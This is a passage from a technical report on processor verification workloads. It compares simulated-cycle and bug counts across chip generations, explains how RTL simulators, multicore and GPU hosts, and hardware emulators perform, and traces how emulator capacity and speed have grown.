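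SiCortex (2007) reported that the simulations used to check the chip for its new supercomputer took 230 years of computing time, on servers that cost $250,000. The company calculated that its own 648-core machine, built from the finished chips, would run over three times as many simulations per dollar and save $17,000 a year in electricity. This is a sales claim, but it gives an estimate of how much one generation of chips could help in simulating the next.

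IBM's 2010 POWER7 had eight cores, compared with two in POWER6, and each core could run four threads, or streams of instructions, at once instead of two. IBM also allowed about a year less for the project. Schubert, Roesner and colleagues (2011), in *Functional verification of the IBM POWER7 microprocessor and POWER7 multiprocessor systems*, write that simply extending the methods used for POWER4 through POWER6 "was not possible". Ludden (2010), in *Mainline Functional Verification of IBM's POWER7 Processor Core*, reports twice as many cycles of software simulation on the core as for POWER6. IBM also ran seven times as many cycles on accelerators, which are machines built to simulate chips.

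IBM's engineers also changed the tests for POWER7. They used to run random programs of similar length on every thread, but one often finished early and no longer interfered with the others. In the new tests, they ran a long random program on one thread and short endless loops on the others, so that the threads competed for the same parts of the core until the end of the test. The loops are only a few instructions long, so these tests are also quick to generate. The new tests exposed 23 bugs of a kind that IBM had usually found only in finished chips.

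IBM's newest processors have far more transistors than the Pentium 4. Joseph and Rayadurgam (2024), in *Hardware Verification for High-Performance Designs in the Next Generation*, put Power10 at 18 billion and Telum II, a mainframe processor, at 43 billion, which is about a thousand times the Pentium 4's count. They describe software that learns which test settings tend to produce which events, so engineers can search for good tests with less simulation. They don't give totals for cycles or bugs.

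The table collects the main figures, with dashes where these accounts give none.

| Processor | Account published | Transistors | Simulated cycles | Computing used | Bugs found before first silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC NVAX | 1992 | 1.3 million | about 1 billion | about 2.4 processor-years | about 22 a month |
| IBM RISC System/6000 processor | 1995 | – | 15 billion | hundreds of computers for a year | – |
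| IBM 64-bit PowerPC | 1995 | – | a fifth of an earlier processor's | – | 600 |
| DEC Alpha 21164 | 1995 | 9.3 million | – | – | over 600 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2001 | 42 million | 238 billion | several thousand computers | 7,855 |
| SiCortex | 2007 | – | – | 230 years of computing | – |
| IBM POWER7 | 2010 | 1.2 billion | twice POWER6's (software, core only) | – | – |
| IBM Power10 | 2024 | 18 billion | – | – | – |
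| IBM Telum II | 2024 | 43 billion | – | – | – |

### Why the totals are hard to compare

How fast cycles appear to have grown depends mostly on which processor is the starting point. From NVAX to the Pentium 4, cycles increased about 240-fold while transistors increased 32-fold. But IBM's RISC System/6000 processor had already taken 15 times as many cycles as NVAX, and from that processor to the Pentium 4, cycles increased only 16-fold.

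Companies also count different things as a cycle. DEC's billion cycles are all cycles of the whole chip, while Intel's total includes cycles of single clusters, which take much less computing. Emulators, which are special machines, distort the totals even more, because a company that counts emulated cycles can easily report many times more cycles than one that leaves them out. At 300 kilohertz, in the range that Intel reported for its emulation of the first Pentium, an emulator would run the Pentium 4's 238 billion cycles in about nine days.

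Bug counts have a similar problem. DEC began its official count for the Alpha only after it had put all the parts together and run some tests successfully, while Intel's count includes the bugs it found in separate clusters. The Pentium 4 therefore appears to have had 13 times as many bugs as the Alpha, but it had only about four times as many counting just those Intel found by simulating the whole chip.

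The published cases are probably not typical either. DEC, IBM, Intel and SiCortex described projects whose first chips worked well, and a company whose first chips failed has little reason to publish the details. These accounts are good evidence of what successful projects did and which methods found their bugs, but much weaker evidence of how fast the industry's workload has grown.

### Growth from one processor to the next

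Comparisons within a single company avoid some of these problems, since the same engineers often did the counting.

| Change | Transistors | Simulated cycles | Bugs before first silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro to Pentium 4 | 7.6 times | – | 4.5 times |
| RISC System/6000 processor to 64-bit PowerPC | – | 0.2 times | – |
| POWER6 to POWER7 | 1.5 times | 2 times in software (core only), 7 times on accelerators | – |

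Intel found 350 per cent more bugs in the Pentium 4 than in the Pentium Pro, which implies about 1,750 for the older chip. The number of transistors grew faster, from 5.5 million to 42 million, but part of that increase was memory. The Pentium 4 had a 256-kilobyte cache on the chip, which takes about 13 million transistors at six per bit, while the Pentium Pro's equivalent cache was on a separate piece of silicon. Without that cache, the number of transistors grew a little over fivefold, close to the 4.5-fold increase in bugs. This comparison shows no sign that bugs increased much faster than logic.

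Reusing microcode algorithms held down the number of bugs in the Pentium 4. Microcode had accounted for over 30 per cent of the Pentium Pro's bugs, because Intel had to write it from scratch for its new out-of-order design. Intel could use many of the same algorithms in the Pentium 4, and microcode's share fell below 14 per cent. Microcode bugs therefore roughly doubled at most, while all other bugs increased at least fivefold. An Intel study of the Pentium 4 attributed 12.7 per cent of its bugs to slips such as typing errors, 11.4 per cent to miscommunication and only 3.9 per cent specifically to the complexity of the design, though Bentley thinks complexity also contributed to some of the others.

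Finding 4.5 times as many bugs could take much more than 4.5 times as much simulation, because the last bugs in a design can take far more cycles to find than the first. Aharon and colleagues call the number of bugs "a very rough measure" of the complexity of a design and its verification. They found 450, 480 and 600 bugs in three PowerPC processors for the same line of IBM computers.

The POWER7 figures come closer to measuring the workload because they count cycles. The number of core cycles simulated in software doubled, as did the number of threads per core. The increase from two cores to eight doesn't affect this figure, because engineers were simulating only one core. The computing needed probably more than doubled, because a core with four threads has more logic to simulate on each cycle. IBM advertised POWER7 systems as having up to three or four times the performance of POWER6 systems.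 If simulation sped up that much, the new machines could have handled twice as many cycles for the next core, even if each cycle took 50% more computing. Ludden gives no corresponding figure for the whole eight-core chip, where the cores share memory and their interactions also have to be checked.

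## How much does a faster computer speed up chip simulation?

A new computer often speeds up chip simulation by a different amount than other work, because simulators use a processor in an unusual way. It may run them much faster or hardly any faster, depending on the size of the simulated chip and on whether engineers are running many short tests or one long one. The POWER7 estimate was based on the assumption that simulation speeds up as much as other work.

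Speed matters most for long runs. The table shows how long a test of 10 billion simulated cycles takes at different speeds.

| Speed | Time for 10 billion cycles |
|---|---|
| 3 kHz (software simulation of a large processor) | 39 days |
| 4.5 kHz (the same, on a computer 1.5 times as fast) | 26 days |
| 1 MHz (within reach of an emulator) | under 3 hours |
| 2 GHz (the finished chip) | 5 seconds |

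The faster computer saves almost two weeks, but the simulation still runs over 400,000 times slower than the chip.

### How a simulator works

Before a simulation starts, a compiler turns the RTL description into a graph. Each node is a register (a storage element) or a piece of logic such as an adder, and the connections are wires. The compiler orders the nodes so that each one comes after those whose results it needs, then writes a program that evaluates them in that order. Verilator, the most widely used open-source simulator, writes this program in C++. An ordinary compiler then translates it into instructions for the host, the computer that will run the simulation. Simulators that compile a design this way are nearly 100 times as fast as those that interpret it while running, according to *ARMOR* (Tang, Mu and colleagues, 2026).

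In each simulated cycle, the program first computes every register's next value from the current values. It then replaces all the current values with the next ones, as a clock tick does on the real chip.

The two-bit counter from the first section shows why the program has to keep the two sets of values separate. The counter's lower bit flips on every tick, and its upper bit flips whenever the lower bit is 1. When the counter is at 1, both bits flip and it goes to 2. If the program overwrote the lower bit first, it would read that bit as 0 when it came to the upper bit, so the upper bit would stay at 0 and the counter would go to 0 instead of 2.

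This method gives the values only at clock ticks. Some simulators also model the delay in each gate, but *Manticore* (Emami, Pourghannad and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody knows those delays early in a project.

### Evaluating everything or only what changed

Verilator evaluates every node on every cycle, although most of a processor's logic is idle at any moment. When Chen and colleagues simulated XiangShan running a small benchmark program, only about 4.6 per cent of the nodes were active in a typical cycle.

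Some simulators therefore give each node a flag. The program evaluates a node only if its flag is set, and if the node's value changes, the program sets the flags of the nodes that use it. The cost of a simulated cycle is then

number of nodes × [checking a flag + active share × (evaluating a node + setting flags)].

Suppose that evaluating a node takes 5 instructions, checking its flag takes 2 and setting other flags takes 5. With 4.6 per cent of nodes active, the simulation takes an average of 2 + 0.046 × 10, or about 2.5, instructions per node, compared with 5 without flags, so it runs twice as fast. With half the nodes active, the average rises to 7 and the simulation runs slower than it would without flags.

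Flags therefore work better for simulating processors than for simulating AI accelerators, which keep many arithmetic units busy at once. Tang and colleagues tested two simulators that skip inactive logic. Both were slower than the simulators that evaluate all the logic when simulating AI accelerators, but they were generally faster than most of those simulators when simulating processors.

In the example with few active nodes, most of the remaining work is checking flags. Chen and colleagues found the same on XiangShan, where 82 per cent of the branch instructions (those that choose what to execute next) only checked flags. Their simulator, GSIM, puts nodes that tend to change together under a single flag. It also removes redundant logic and checks each reset signal once per cycle instead of at every register. GSIM splits a wide signal when different parts of the chip use different bits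 of it, so that a change in some bits doesn't cause work for parts that use only the others.

On the same desktop computer, GSIM was 7.3 times as fast as Verilator running on one core when simulating XiangShan starting Linux. It was 20 times as fast for a benchmark on Rocket, a smaller processor. For samples from a range of standard programs running on XiangShan, it was 3.7 times as fast on average, and still slightly faster than Verilator with eight threads.

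### Why large designs strain a processor

Chen and colleagues also used Verilator to simulate four processors of very different sizes, again using one thread on a desktop computer. The last column is the speed multiplied by the number of nodes.

| Simulated processor | Nodes | Simulated cycles per second | Nodes evaluated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undergraduate's design | 9,933 | 900,000 | 8.9 billion |
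| Rocket | 234,807 | 30,000 | 7.0 billion |
| BOOM | 571,038 | 9,000 | 5.1 billion |
| XiangShan | 6,218,427 | 900 | 5.6 billion |

XiangShan has about 630 times as many nodes as the student's processor, but its simulation ran 1,000 times slower. The desktop computer had more work to do on each cycle and did it less efficiently.

Much of the lost efficiency comes from the host's caches. Most programs spend their time in loops, so a processor runs them quickly by keeping recently used instructions and data in small, fast memories near its cores. A simulator's code is more like one long list, and the processor executes most of it only once per simulated cycle. By the time the next cycle starts, newer instructions have pushed the first ones out of the cache.

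A higher clock speed does little for a core that is waiting for instructions from memory. Simulating one cycle can require hundreds or thousands of kilobytes of instructions, but on the server that Tang and colleagues used, each core's fastest instruction cache holds 32 kilobytes. When the server ran Verilator, over 70 per cent of the slots in which a core could have started an operation stayed empty because the instructions had not arrived.

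Another set of tests showed a greater loss of efficiency, although the designs differed less in size. In *PARENDI*, Emami, Bourgeat and Larus (2024) simulated grids of 1 to 222 small Rocket cores. The largest grid needed about 76 times as many instructions per simulated cycle as the smallest, but on one thread of an Intel server it ran 287 times slower, at 430 simulated cycles a second instead of 123,000. The server executed instructions for the largest grid at about a quarter of the rate it reached for the smallest.

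ARMOR, a simulator built by Tang and colleagues, reduces the amount of code by packing several narrow signals into one 64-bit word. Over 80 per cent of the nodes in the designs they analysed handle fewer than 16 bits, but the host can process 64 bits with one instruction. A single AND instruction can therefore replace, say, eight 8-bit AND nodes. Even with the extra work of packing and unpacking, the graph shrinks by about a third on average. ARMOR was 1.6 times as fast as RepCut, an earlier simulator, on processors and 2.7 times as fast on AI accelerators.

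ARMOR works best on chips with many identical parts. As one AI accelerator grew from 4 arithmetic units to 400, ARMOR's advantage over RepCut rose from 1.5 times to 4.6 times. Copied units, which add few new tests, can therefore take relatively little computing time to simulate as well. ARMOR's advantage was larger on a desktop computer with small caches than on the server. This suggests that compact code and larger caches partly solve the same problem, so the speedup from using both is probably less than the two gains multiplied together.

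### Why one run is hard to spread over many cores

Much of the extra speed of newer processors comes from having more cores. Emami and colleagues compared the growth of chips with the much slower growth in single-core speed. They concluded that simulating today's chips as fast as engineers simulated those of 2006 would require splitting each simulation across hundreds or thousands of cores.

In principle, the work of simulating a chip is easy to divide among cores, because computing one register's next value doesn't require any other register's next value. Each core can take a share of the registers, but every core must finish before any of them can start the next simulated cycle. In the usual scheme, the cores compute, wait for each other, exchange the new register values and wait again. The time per simulated cycle is the total time for these four steps.

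The waits are short, but there are many of them. On a 56-core Intel server, one wait can take a few thousand server clock ticks. At 3.5 GHz, two waits of 2,000 ticks in each simulated cycle take just over a microsecond, which would keep the simulation below a million cycles a second even if the chip had no logic to evaluate.

For a small design, this waiting takes more time than the extra threads save. Verilator simulated a tiny processor at 14 million cycles a second on one thread of that server, but at only 490,000 on two. The 222-core grid has far more work between waits, and 28 threads simulated it about 21 times as fast as one. Using more than 28 threads slowed the simulation, because the server has two processors with 28 cores each and messages between the processors take longer.

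Using more cores occasionally speeds up simulation by a larger factor than the increase in cores. On an AMD server, eight threads simulated a 13-core design almost 11 times as fast as one thread. Each extra core added its own caches, so more of the simulator's code and data fitted in cache.

Simulating a cycle takes at least as long as its slowest indivisible piece of work, however many cores there are. One of the nine designs in the Manticore tests was a JPEG decoder, in which one long calculation has to happen in sequence. Simulating the decoder on many cores was only about 17 per cent faster than on one.

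Emami, Pourghannad and colleagues built Manticore, a computer for chip simulation with 225 simple cores, on an FPGA. Its compiler avoids the waits by calculating in advance when each core will finish and when each message will arrive. If one core needs data from external memory, all of them stop together. The cores ran at 475 MHz, about a tenth of the clock speed of a fast desktop computer. Manticore was still faster than Verilator on eight of the nine designs, even when Verilator could use several threads. On average it was 2.1 to 4.2 times as fast, depending on the computer running Verilator. On the ninth design, a JPEG decoder, Verilator running on a single thread of a desktop computer was about 20 times as fast as Manticore.

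Parendi, a simulator by Emami, Bourgeat and Larus, runs on processors that Graphcore designed for AI. Each processor has 1,472 cores, so four have 5,888. The individual cores are slow, and one was 84 times slower than an Intel core at simulating the tiny processor. Parendi was up to about four times as fast on large designs as Verilator running on the better of two servers, but it was slower on the smallest designs.

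Results were more encouraging when the design and the host grew together. As a grid of larger Rocket cores grew from 46 cores to 97, Parendi went from using 2,944 Graphcore cores to 5,888 and its speed stayed at 38,000 to 39,000 cycles a second, while Verilator's speed on the Intel server fell from 14,700 to 9,300. A host that gains cores as fast as the design does can therefore sometimes maintain simulation speed, at least when the design grows by adding copies of the same core and the host's cores communicate quickly. Adding host cores without enlarging the design helped much less. With a 78-core grid, going from one Graphcore processor to four raised the speed by only 60 per cent.

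In *CCSS*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a 1,296-core chip that would simulate three small designs at about 3 million cycles a second, 7 to 13 times as fast as Manticore. They have not built the chip, and the speeds come from a simulation that assumes a 1.5 GHz clock. Manticore ran on an FPGA at less than a third of that clock speed, so part of the advantage comes from comparing a custom chip with an FPGA.

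### The same simulator on newer computers

The Manticore tests also show how much a newer host speeds up simulation with the same software. Emami and colleagues ran Verilator on an overclocked desktop and two cloud servers. The table gives the speeds for two of the nine designs, in thousands of simulated cycles per second.

| Host processor | Released | AI accelerator, one thread | AI accelerator, several threads | 16-core processor, one thread | 16-core processor, several threads |
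|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7 (desktop) | 2018 | 41 | 160 | 97 | 142 |
| Intel Xeon (server) | 2019 | 32 | 95 | 97 | 73 |
| AMD EPYC (server) | 2022 | 32 | 147 | 109 | 163 |

Averaged over all nine designs, the 2022 server was no faster than the 2019 server when each used one thread. The 2018 desktop, with its higher clock speed, was over 20 per cent faster than either server. With several threads, the 2022 server was about twice as fast as the 2019 one.

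Newer hosts can be slower than older ones. In the Parendi tests, an AMD server with processors from late 2022 simulated a six-core grid 1.9 times as fast as an Intel server with processors from 2021, but on the 222-core grid the Intel server was 1.4 times as fast as the AMD one. The AMD processor consists of several smaller chips with eight cores each, and on the larger designs Verilator gained little from using more than one of them. A company can reliably find out how much a new computer will help only by running its own designs on it.

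### Many tests or one long run

Most verification involves thousands of separate tests, which engineers can run on different computers without splitting any one simulation. Suppose they have 1,000 tests of a million cycles each, and a computer simulates 1,000 cycles a second. One computer needs 11.6 days for all the tests, while 1,000 computers need less than 17 minutes. A single test of a billion cycles also takes 11.6 days on one computer, but adding the other 999 would do little to shorten it. A computer with faster cores speeds up both jobs, while one with more cores of the same speed mainly helps with the separate tests.

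Graphics processors are an extreme case of this difference. They run the same instruction on different data in groups of threads, so they are good at simulating one chip with thousands of different inputs. RTLFlow, a 2022 simulator that runs on graphics processors, is about as fast as Verilator when it runs 1,000 tests at once and 40 times as fast with 64,000. But such simulators can be up to ten times slower than Verilator on a single long run, according to Feng and colleagues.

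Memory is another obstacle. The 222-core grid uses about 42 megabytes of data on each simulated cycle, and every test needs its own copy. A thousand tests would take 42 gigabytes, and 64,000 would take more than 2.5 terabytes, far more than one graphics processor can hold.

Starting an operating system is a typical long simulation. Feng and colleagues mention one that took 700 million cycles. This would take nine days at the 900 cycles a second that Verilator reached on XiangShan, and about 29 hours at GSIM's speed.

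Engineers can sometimes split a long simulation into parts that start from saved states. For their tests on standard programs, Chen and colleagues picked representative stretches of 40 million instructions, which different computers can simulate at the same time. This works well for estimating how fast a processor will be but is less useful for finding bugs, because it skips most of the program and an error in one stretch can't cause a failure in a later one.

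A faster host also shortens the compilation needed before simulation. Verilator took close to eight hours and about a terabyte of memory to compile the 222-core grid, and engineers have to recompile after changing the design. The time it takes to compile for FPGAs is the main reason engineers don't run every test on them. Feng and colleagues compared software simulation with FPGAs on a design that needed two FPGAs. Including compilation, a million-cycle test took about four minutes in software and 13 hours on the FPGAs. A trillion-cycle test took three years in software and under nine days on the FPGAs.

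### NVIDIA's Vera and Rosa

NVIDIA sells most of the graphics processors used for AI, but it still relies on ordinary processors (CPUs) for much of its own verification. NVIDIA acknowledges that logic simulation and formal verification often depend on fast individual cores. In July 2026, the company announced that it was running design software on its own Vera CPU, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

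NVIDIA is using the 88-core Vera processor to design future graphics processors and Rosa, which will succeed Vera in 2028. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) quotes Tim Costa, who runs NVIDIA's computational engineering business, on "putting Vera to work helping design Rosa". The work includes simulation, formal verification and layout.

NVIDIA has reported results for two programs, Synopsys's simulator VCS and Cadence's formal verification tool Jasper. Both ran up to 1.5 times as fast on selected jobs, but NVIDIA did not describe the designs or their sizes. It calls the tests early and is still working with Cadence and Synopsys to adapt the software to Vera, so the figures may improve.

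Vera was 1.5 times as fast as another computer, which the company's written announcement doesn't name. A slide reproduced in *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Slashes Chip Verification Times at Cadence and Synopsys* (Mujtaba, 2026) labels it the "NVIDIA Production Solution", presumably the machines NVIDIA's engineers were already using. Burt reports that Costa compared Vera with AMD's "Epyc Torrent" systems, probably a mishearing of Turin, AMD's name for a line of server processors launched in 2024. If so, the figure shows how much NVIDIA's engineers gained by switching from a competitor's chip, but not how much faster Vera is than NVIDIA's previous processor, Grace.

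The VCS test used the same number of cores on both machines, which favours a processor with fewer, faster cores. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, looked at NVIDIA's results on a general benchmark that keeps all the cores busy. A server with two Vera chips scored 925, and one with two 128-core AMD EPYC 9755 chips, from the Turin line, scored 898. Vera did about 1.5 times as much work per core but only 3 per cent more per server. Other servers with Turin chips scored over 1,200.

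If chip simulation follows the same pattern, a Vera server would finish each test sooner than an AMD server but run fewer tests at once, so the number of tests completed in a day would hardly change. The faster server would help most with long runs and when engineers are waiting for one result before they can fix a bug.

The gain would also disappear if each simulated cycle of Rosa took 1.5 times as much computing as a cycle of the previous design. And NVIDIA may not use the extra speed to finish sooner. It says engineers can also use it to complete more validation "within the same development window", which would make Rosa better tested without bringing its tapeout forward.

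## Do machines built only to simulate chips keep pace?

Since about 2012, the largest emulators have grown at roughly the same rate as the chips they imitate, but they have not become much faster. Most run a large design at one to five million simulated cycles a second, hundreds or thousands of times slower than the finished chip. Chip companies keep buying them because they are still hundreds of times faster than software simulation.

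### Simulation machines of the 1980s

By 1981 IBM's engineers had found the previous generation of computers useful for designing the current one (Case et al., 1981). But those computers simulated logic very slowly. *EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson et al., 2000) reports that a System/370 mainframe simulated a model of a multiprocessor computer at half a cycle per second. Memory was also short. According to SemiWiki, when a design did not fit, the computer had to keep swapping parts of it to disk, which made runs far longer.

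IBM had two experimental simulation machines by 1982 and then built the Engineering Verification Engine (EVE) for regular use. EVE had a large network of simple processors that could only evaluate logic. Each processor held a list of up to 8,192 instructions, and EVE completed one simulated cycle each time all the processors had run through their lists. It ran the multiprocessor model at 250 to 1,000 cycles a second, or 500 to 2,000 times as fast as the mainframe.

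EVE could in theory evaluate 2.2 billion gates a second, but it lost time whenever it exchanged data with the ordinary computer that supplied the tests and checked the results. IBM's engineers therefore turned some of the tests and checks into extra logic and loaded it into EVE along with the design. At the peak, IBM's product teams shared nine EVE machines.

Fujitsu also built a machine for simulation, after simulating its M780 mainframe on the older M380. The new machine had up to 64 special processors, and Fujitsu said it was 3,000 times as fast as an M380 at this work. Yet Tech Monitor reported that the company hoped only to halve the time for testing a new design, to six months. Either the engineers' own work took up much of the year, or Fujitsu meant to use most of the extra speed to run more tests.

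### How an emulator works

To load a design into an emulator, software first turns the RTL description into gates. It then divides the gates among the machine's chips, keeping closely connected logic together so that few signals cross between chips. During a run, the chips each compute their share of a simulated cycle, exchange signals and start the next cycle together.

Some emulators, like EVE, are arrays of simple processors. Each processor runs through a list of instructions once per simulated cycle, so the emulator's speed depends mainly on the length of the lists. If each processor executes 100 million instructions a second, a list of 256 allows about 390,000 simulated cycles a second, and a list of 8,192 only about 12,000. In the late 1990s, IBM built both long-list and short-list machines. Awan, a low-cost machine, allowed lists of about 128,000 instructions and simulated the Power4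 processor at just over 2,500 cycles a second. ET3 had many more processors, with lists of at most 256, and reached 50,000 to 1 million cycles a second at a much higher price. A maker with better chips can therefore simulate a larger design at the same speed, or the same design faster.

Other emulators use FPGAs. An FPGA contains thousands or millions of small tables, and the compiler fills each one with the outputs of a piece of logic for every combination of inputs. The compiler also sets the switches that connect the tables. All the logic operates at once, so a design that fits in one FPGA can run at tens of megahertz.

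Larger designs run short of pins, which connect the FPGA to the outside. A larger block of logic needs more connections, a pattern engineers call Rent's rule. If 20,000 signals have to leave an FPGA with 1,000 usable pins, each pin must carry 20 signals in turn during every simulated cycle. If each pin can send 100 million signals a second, the emulator can't exceed 5 MHz. SemiWiki describes several wiring schemes that makers tried, none of which removed the problem. In the mid-to-late 1990s, two leading suppliers switched from standard FPGAs to chips of their own design.

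An ordinary computer can still slow an emulator down. Rizzatti (2015) notes in *Lauro on CDNS Palladium-XP2 vs. MENT Veloce 2 vs. SNPS Zebu 3* that Cadence's Palladium XP2 reached its full speed only when the tests were inside the emulator or came from real devices plugged into it. It ran slower when a testbench on a workstation supplied the inputs.

### The first Pentium on 14 machines

Commercial emulation grew out of the FPGA in the later 1980s, and Intel was an early user. *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium* describes the options Intel's engineers had. Software simulation and the accelerators of the time ran at tens of cycles a second and could not practically model the whole computer around the chip. A hand-built prototype could reach megahertz speeds, but it would be hard to change and take about as much effort as designing the processor. Intel chose emulators from Quickturn, although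 nobody in the industry had tried this before.

The engineers spread the Pentium over 14 Quickturn machines, with seven for the integer logic, four for the caches and three for floating-point arithmetic. They put memories, such as the caches' storage, on separate boards. The system ran at 300 kHz. An operating system that needs a billion cycles to start would take 56 minutes at that speed, compared with about a year at 30 cycles a second.

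Intel emulated the Pentium for trillions of cycles before it had any chips. Its engineers started all the major operating systems, ran dozens of applications and found several faults. They credited emulation with saving a few months in bringing the Pentium into full production in 1993. But they missed the fault in the chip's division table, which Intel did not discover until 1994. The fault affected only rare divisions, and a program that hit one would usually have carried on with a slightly wrong number, so running ordinary software was a poor way to find it.

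### Special processors or FPGAs

Cadence's Palladium, one of today's main emulator families, descends from IBM's ET3. Quickturn sold ET3 as CoBALT, and Cadence bought Quickturn in 1998. Synopsys's ZeBu emulators use standard FPGAs. Veloce, from Mentor Graphics (now part of Siemens), uses FPGAs that Mentor designed for emulation.

The table compares the three in 2015, using Rizzatti's figures. The prices are from Hogan (2013), *Hogan compares Palladium, Veloce, EVE ZeBu, Aldec, Bluespec, Dini*.

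| | Palladium XP2 | Veloce 2 | ZeBu Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from | special processors | special FPGAs | standard FPGAs |
| Gates compiled per hour | 70 million | 40 million | 5 million |
| Top speed | about 2 MHz | about 2 MHz | about 5 MHz |
| Access to internal signals | all, fast | all, fast | all, slow |
| Price per gate (2013) | 2–5 cents | 2–5 cents | 0.5–2 cents |

At those prices, a billion gates of capacity cost $20 million to $50 million with special chips and $5 million to $20 million with standard FPGAs.

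The FPGA machine, ZeBu, ran faster than Palladium but took much longer to get started. Compiling a billion gates took about 200 hours for ZeBu, because software had to find a workable layout for the wiring inside every FPGA, and about 14 hours for Palladium. ZeBu would have caught up only after about 2.2 trillion cycles, which take Palladium 13 days to run. Engineers who are still finding bugs every day change the design sooner than that.

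Rizzatti used to run marketing for ZeBu's original maker and later wrote articles that Mentor sponsored, ties that may bias him in opposite directions. Hogan put ZeBu's compile speed much higher, at 25 to 100 million gates an hour. The gap has probably narrowed since. MfgRobots' *Cadence Unveils Rapid-Performance Emulation & Prototyping Solutions for Billion‑Gate SoC Verification* reports compile times for 10 billion gates of under 10 hours on Cadence's Palladium Z2 and under 24 hours on its FPGA-based Protium X2.

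Compile times can differ widely even for small designs. *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware-Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* (Ganpati, Tamura and Young, 2026) reports that Skymizer, a Taiwanese company that designs AI processors, needed about 10 minutes to compile its design for a Palladium Z3 and about 12 hours for FPGAs. Cadence sells both Palladium and the FPGA-based Protium, and recommends Palladium while engineers are still fixing the hardware. Protium runs designs three to five times as fast, so it suits long runs and software development once the design has settled.

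### Twelve years of larger emulators

The next table tracks the three families. Capacity is the largest design the maker says the machine can hold, and "–" means the sources give no figure.

| Emulator | Year | Capacity (billion gates) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palladium XP2 | 2013 | 2.3 | 1.5–2 MHz |
| Palladium Z1 | 2015 | 9.2 | – |
| Palladium Z2 | 2021 | about 18 | 1.5 times Z1 |
| Palladium Z3 | 2024 | 48 | 1.5 times Z2; about 1 MHz in use |
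| ZeBu Server 3 | 2014 | 3 | up to 5 MHz |
| ZeBu EP1 | 2021 | – | 10 MHz |
| ZeBu Server 5 | 2023 | 30, later over 60 | 2 times its predecessor |
| ZeBu-200 | 2025 | 15.4, later 23 | up to 2 times ZeBu EP2 |
| Veloce 2 | 2012 | 2 | 1.5–2 MHz |
| Veloce Strato+ | 2021 | – | a fifth of Strato CS |
| Veloce Strato CS | 2024 | over 40 | up to 5 MHz |

Each family's capacity has grown about 20-fold in 11 or 12 years. Cadence's Palladium Z1 could hold 9.2 billion gates (Cadence, 2015), and its Z3 can hold up to 48 billion. Synopsys increased ZeBu's capacity from 3 billion gates (Synopsys, 2014) to 60 billion (Synopsys, 2025), reaching the higher figure by linking machines together. Siemens' *Veloce Strato CS Emulation Platform* puts the latest Veloce at over 40 billion.

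Whether emulators have kept up depends on which chips are measured. IBM's largest processors went from 1.2 billion transistors in POWER7 (2010) to 43 billion in Telum II (2024), a rate of about 17-fold in 11 years, and emulators have kept pace with that. But *Verification in the AI Era*, a 2025 Synopsys article by Schirrmeister and De Schutter, says that hardware doubles in size every 18 months. At that rate, hardware would grow about 160-fold in 11 years, leaving emulators with an eighth of the capacity they would need.

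Customers also install systems smaller than the stated maximum. Rizzatti found no Palladium XP2 larger than 1.1 billion gates, about half the limit in the data sheet. A company may also want to emulate more than one chip at a time. Michael Young of Cadence says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Pushing The Limits Of Hardware-Assisted Verification* that many teams now run two chips together to see how they behave as a system.

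Speeds have risen much less. ET3 could reach 1 MHz in 1999, and Ganpati and colleagues give a speed of about 1 MHz in 2026 for Palladium connected to real devices. Cadence claims 1.5 times the speed for Z2 and again for Z3, and quotes the processor designer Arm as seeing up to 50 per cent more speed on Z2. These claims are consistent with the 1 MHz figures if they compare the same design on the old and new machines, because a customer who moves to a larger design at the same time may lose most of the gain.

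The other two families have moved further above 1 MHz. Synopsys (2021) sold ZeBu EP1 as a 10 MHz emulator, and Siemens lists Strato CS at up to 5 MHz, though large designs may not reach these top speeds. A comparison in DeepChip (2013) that favoured special chips put emulators built on them at 1 MHz for designs of any size, and ZeBu below 1 MHz once it needed several boards. Some of the recent improvement has come from software. In March 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced up to twice the speed for ZeBu Server 5, which it had launched three years earlier.

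FPGA prototypes are the fastest. NVIDIA told Synopsys that it had reached 50 MHz on a HAPS-200 prototype, but did not say how much of a chip the prototype held. NVIDIA's software developers use the prototype to write and test programs before the chip exists.

Meanwhile, chip clocks have sped up, so emulators are further behind the chips they emulate than they used to be. A 60 MHz Pentium was 200 times as fast as Intel's emulation of it, while a 2 GHz chip is 2,000 times as fast as an emulator running at 1 MHz.

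An emulator that grows with the chip and stays at the same speed runs the same number of cycles each day for every generation. If engineers need twice as many cycles for a larger chip, they have to buy a second emulator or wait twice as long.

### How many old chips it takes to imitate a new one

An emulator can only contain chips that already exist, and it needs many of them to imitate one new chip, because a gate that engineers can rewire takes up far more silicon than a fixed one. IBM's Telum II has 43 billion transistors, or nearly 11 billion gates at the customary four transistors per gate. Several emulator makers use AMD's VP1902, an FPGA (a chip with rewirable gates) from 2023. One VP1902 seems to provide 42 million gates, the amount that Cadence's desktop-sized Protium X3 offers each of its six users. Imitating Telum II would therefore take roughly 256 VP1902s, or about 130 if half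 of its transistors are memory, which an FPGA stores separately and more compactly. IBM has its own simulation machines, so it may never have used FPGAs this way.

Designs made of many small cores need fewer FPGAs. *EMiX* (2026) describes a 64-core research design that booted Linux on eight linked FPGAs, with no fundamental changes to the RTL.

Better FPGAs account for much of the growth in capacity. Rizzatti put the usable capacity of each FPGA in ZeBu Server 3 at 6.5 million gates, so the machine would need about 460 FPGAs to reach its limit of 3 billion gates. The full-size Protium X3 can hold 48 billion gates across about 1,140 FPGAs of 42 million gates each. Capacity rose 16-fold in ten years, with each FPGA holding 6.5 times as much and the largest machine containing 2.5 times as many. The split is approximate because the two machines come from different companies, but it suggests that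 earlier chips have contributed a great deal to the growth in emulator capacity.

AMD benefits from its own products in this way. It makes the VP1902 FPGAs in Synopsys's newest emulators and prototypes, and it uses Synopsys's machines to check its next CPUs and AI processors. Synopsys quotes AMD as saying that AMD's EPYC server processors help shorten compile times.

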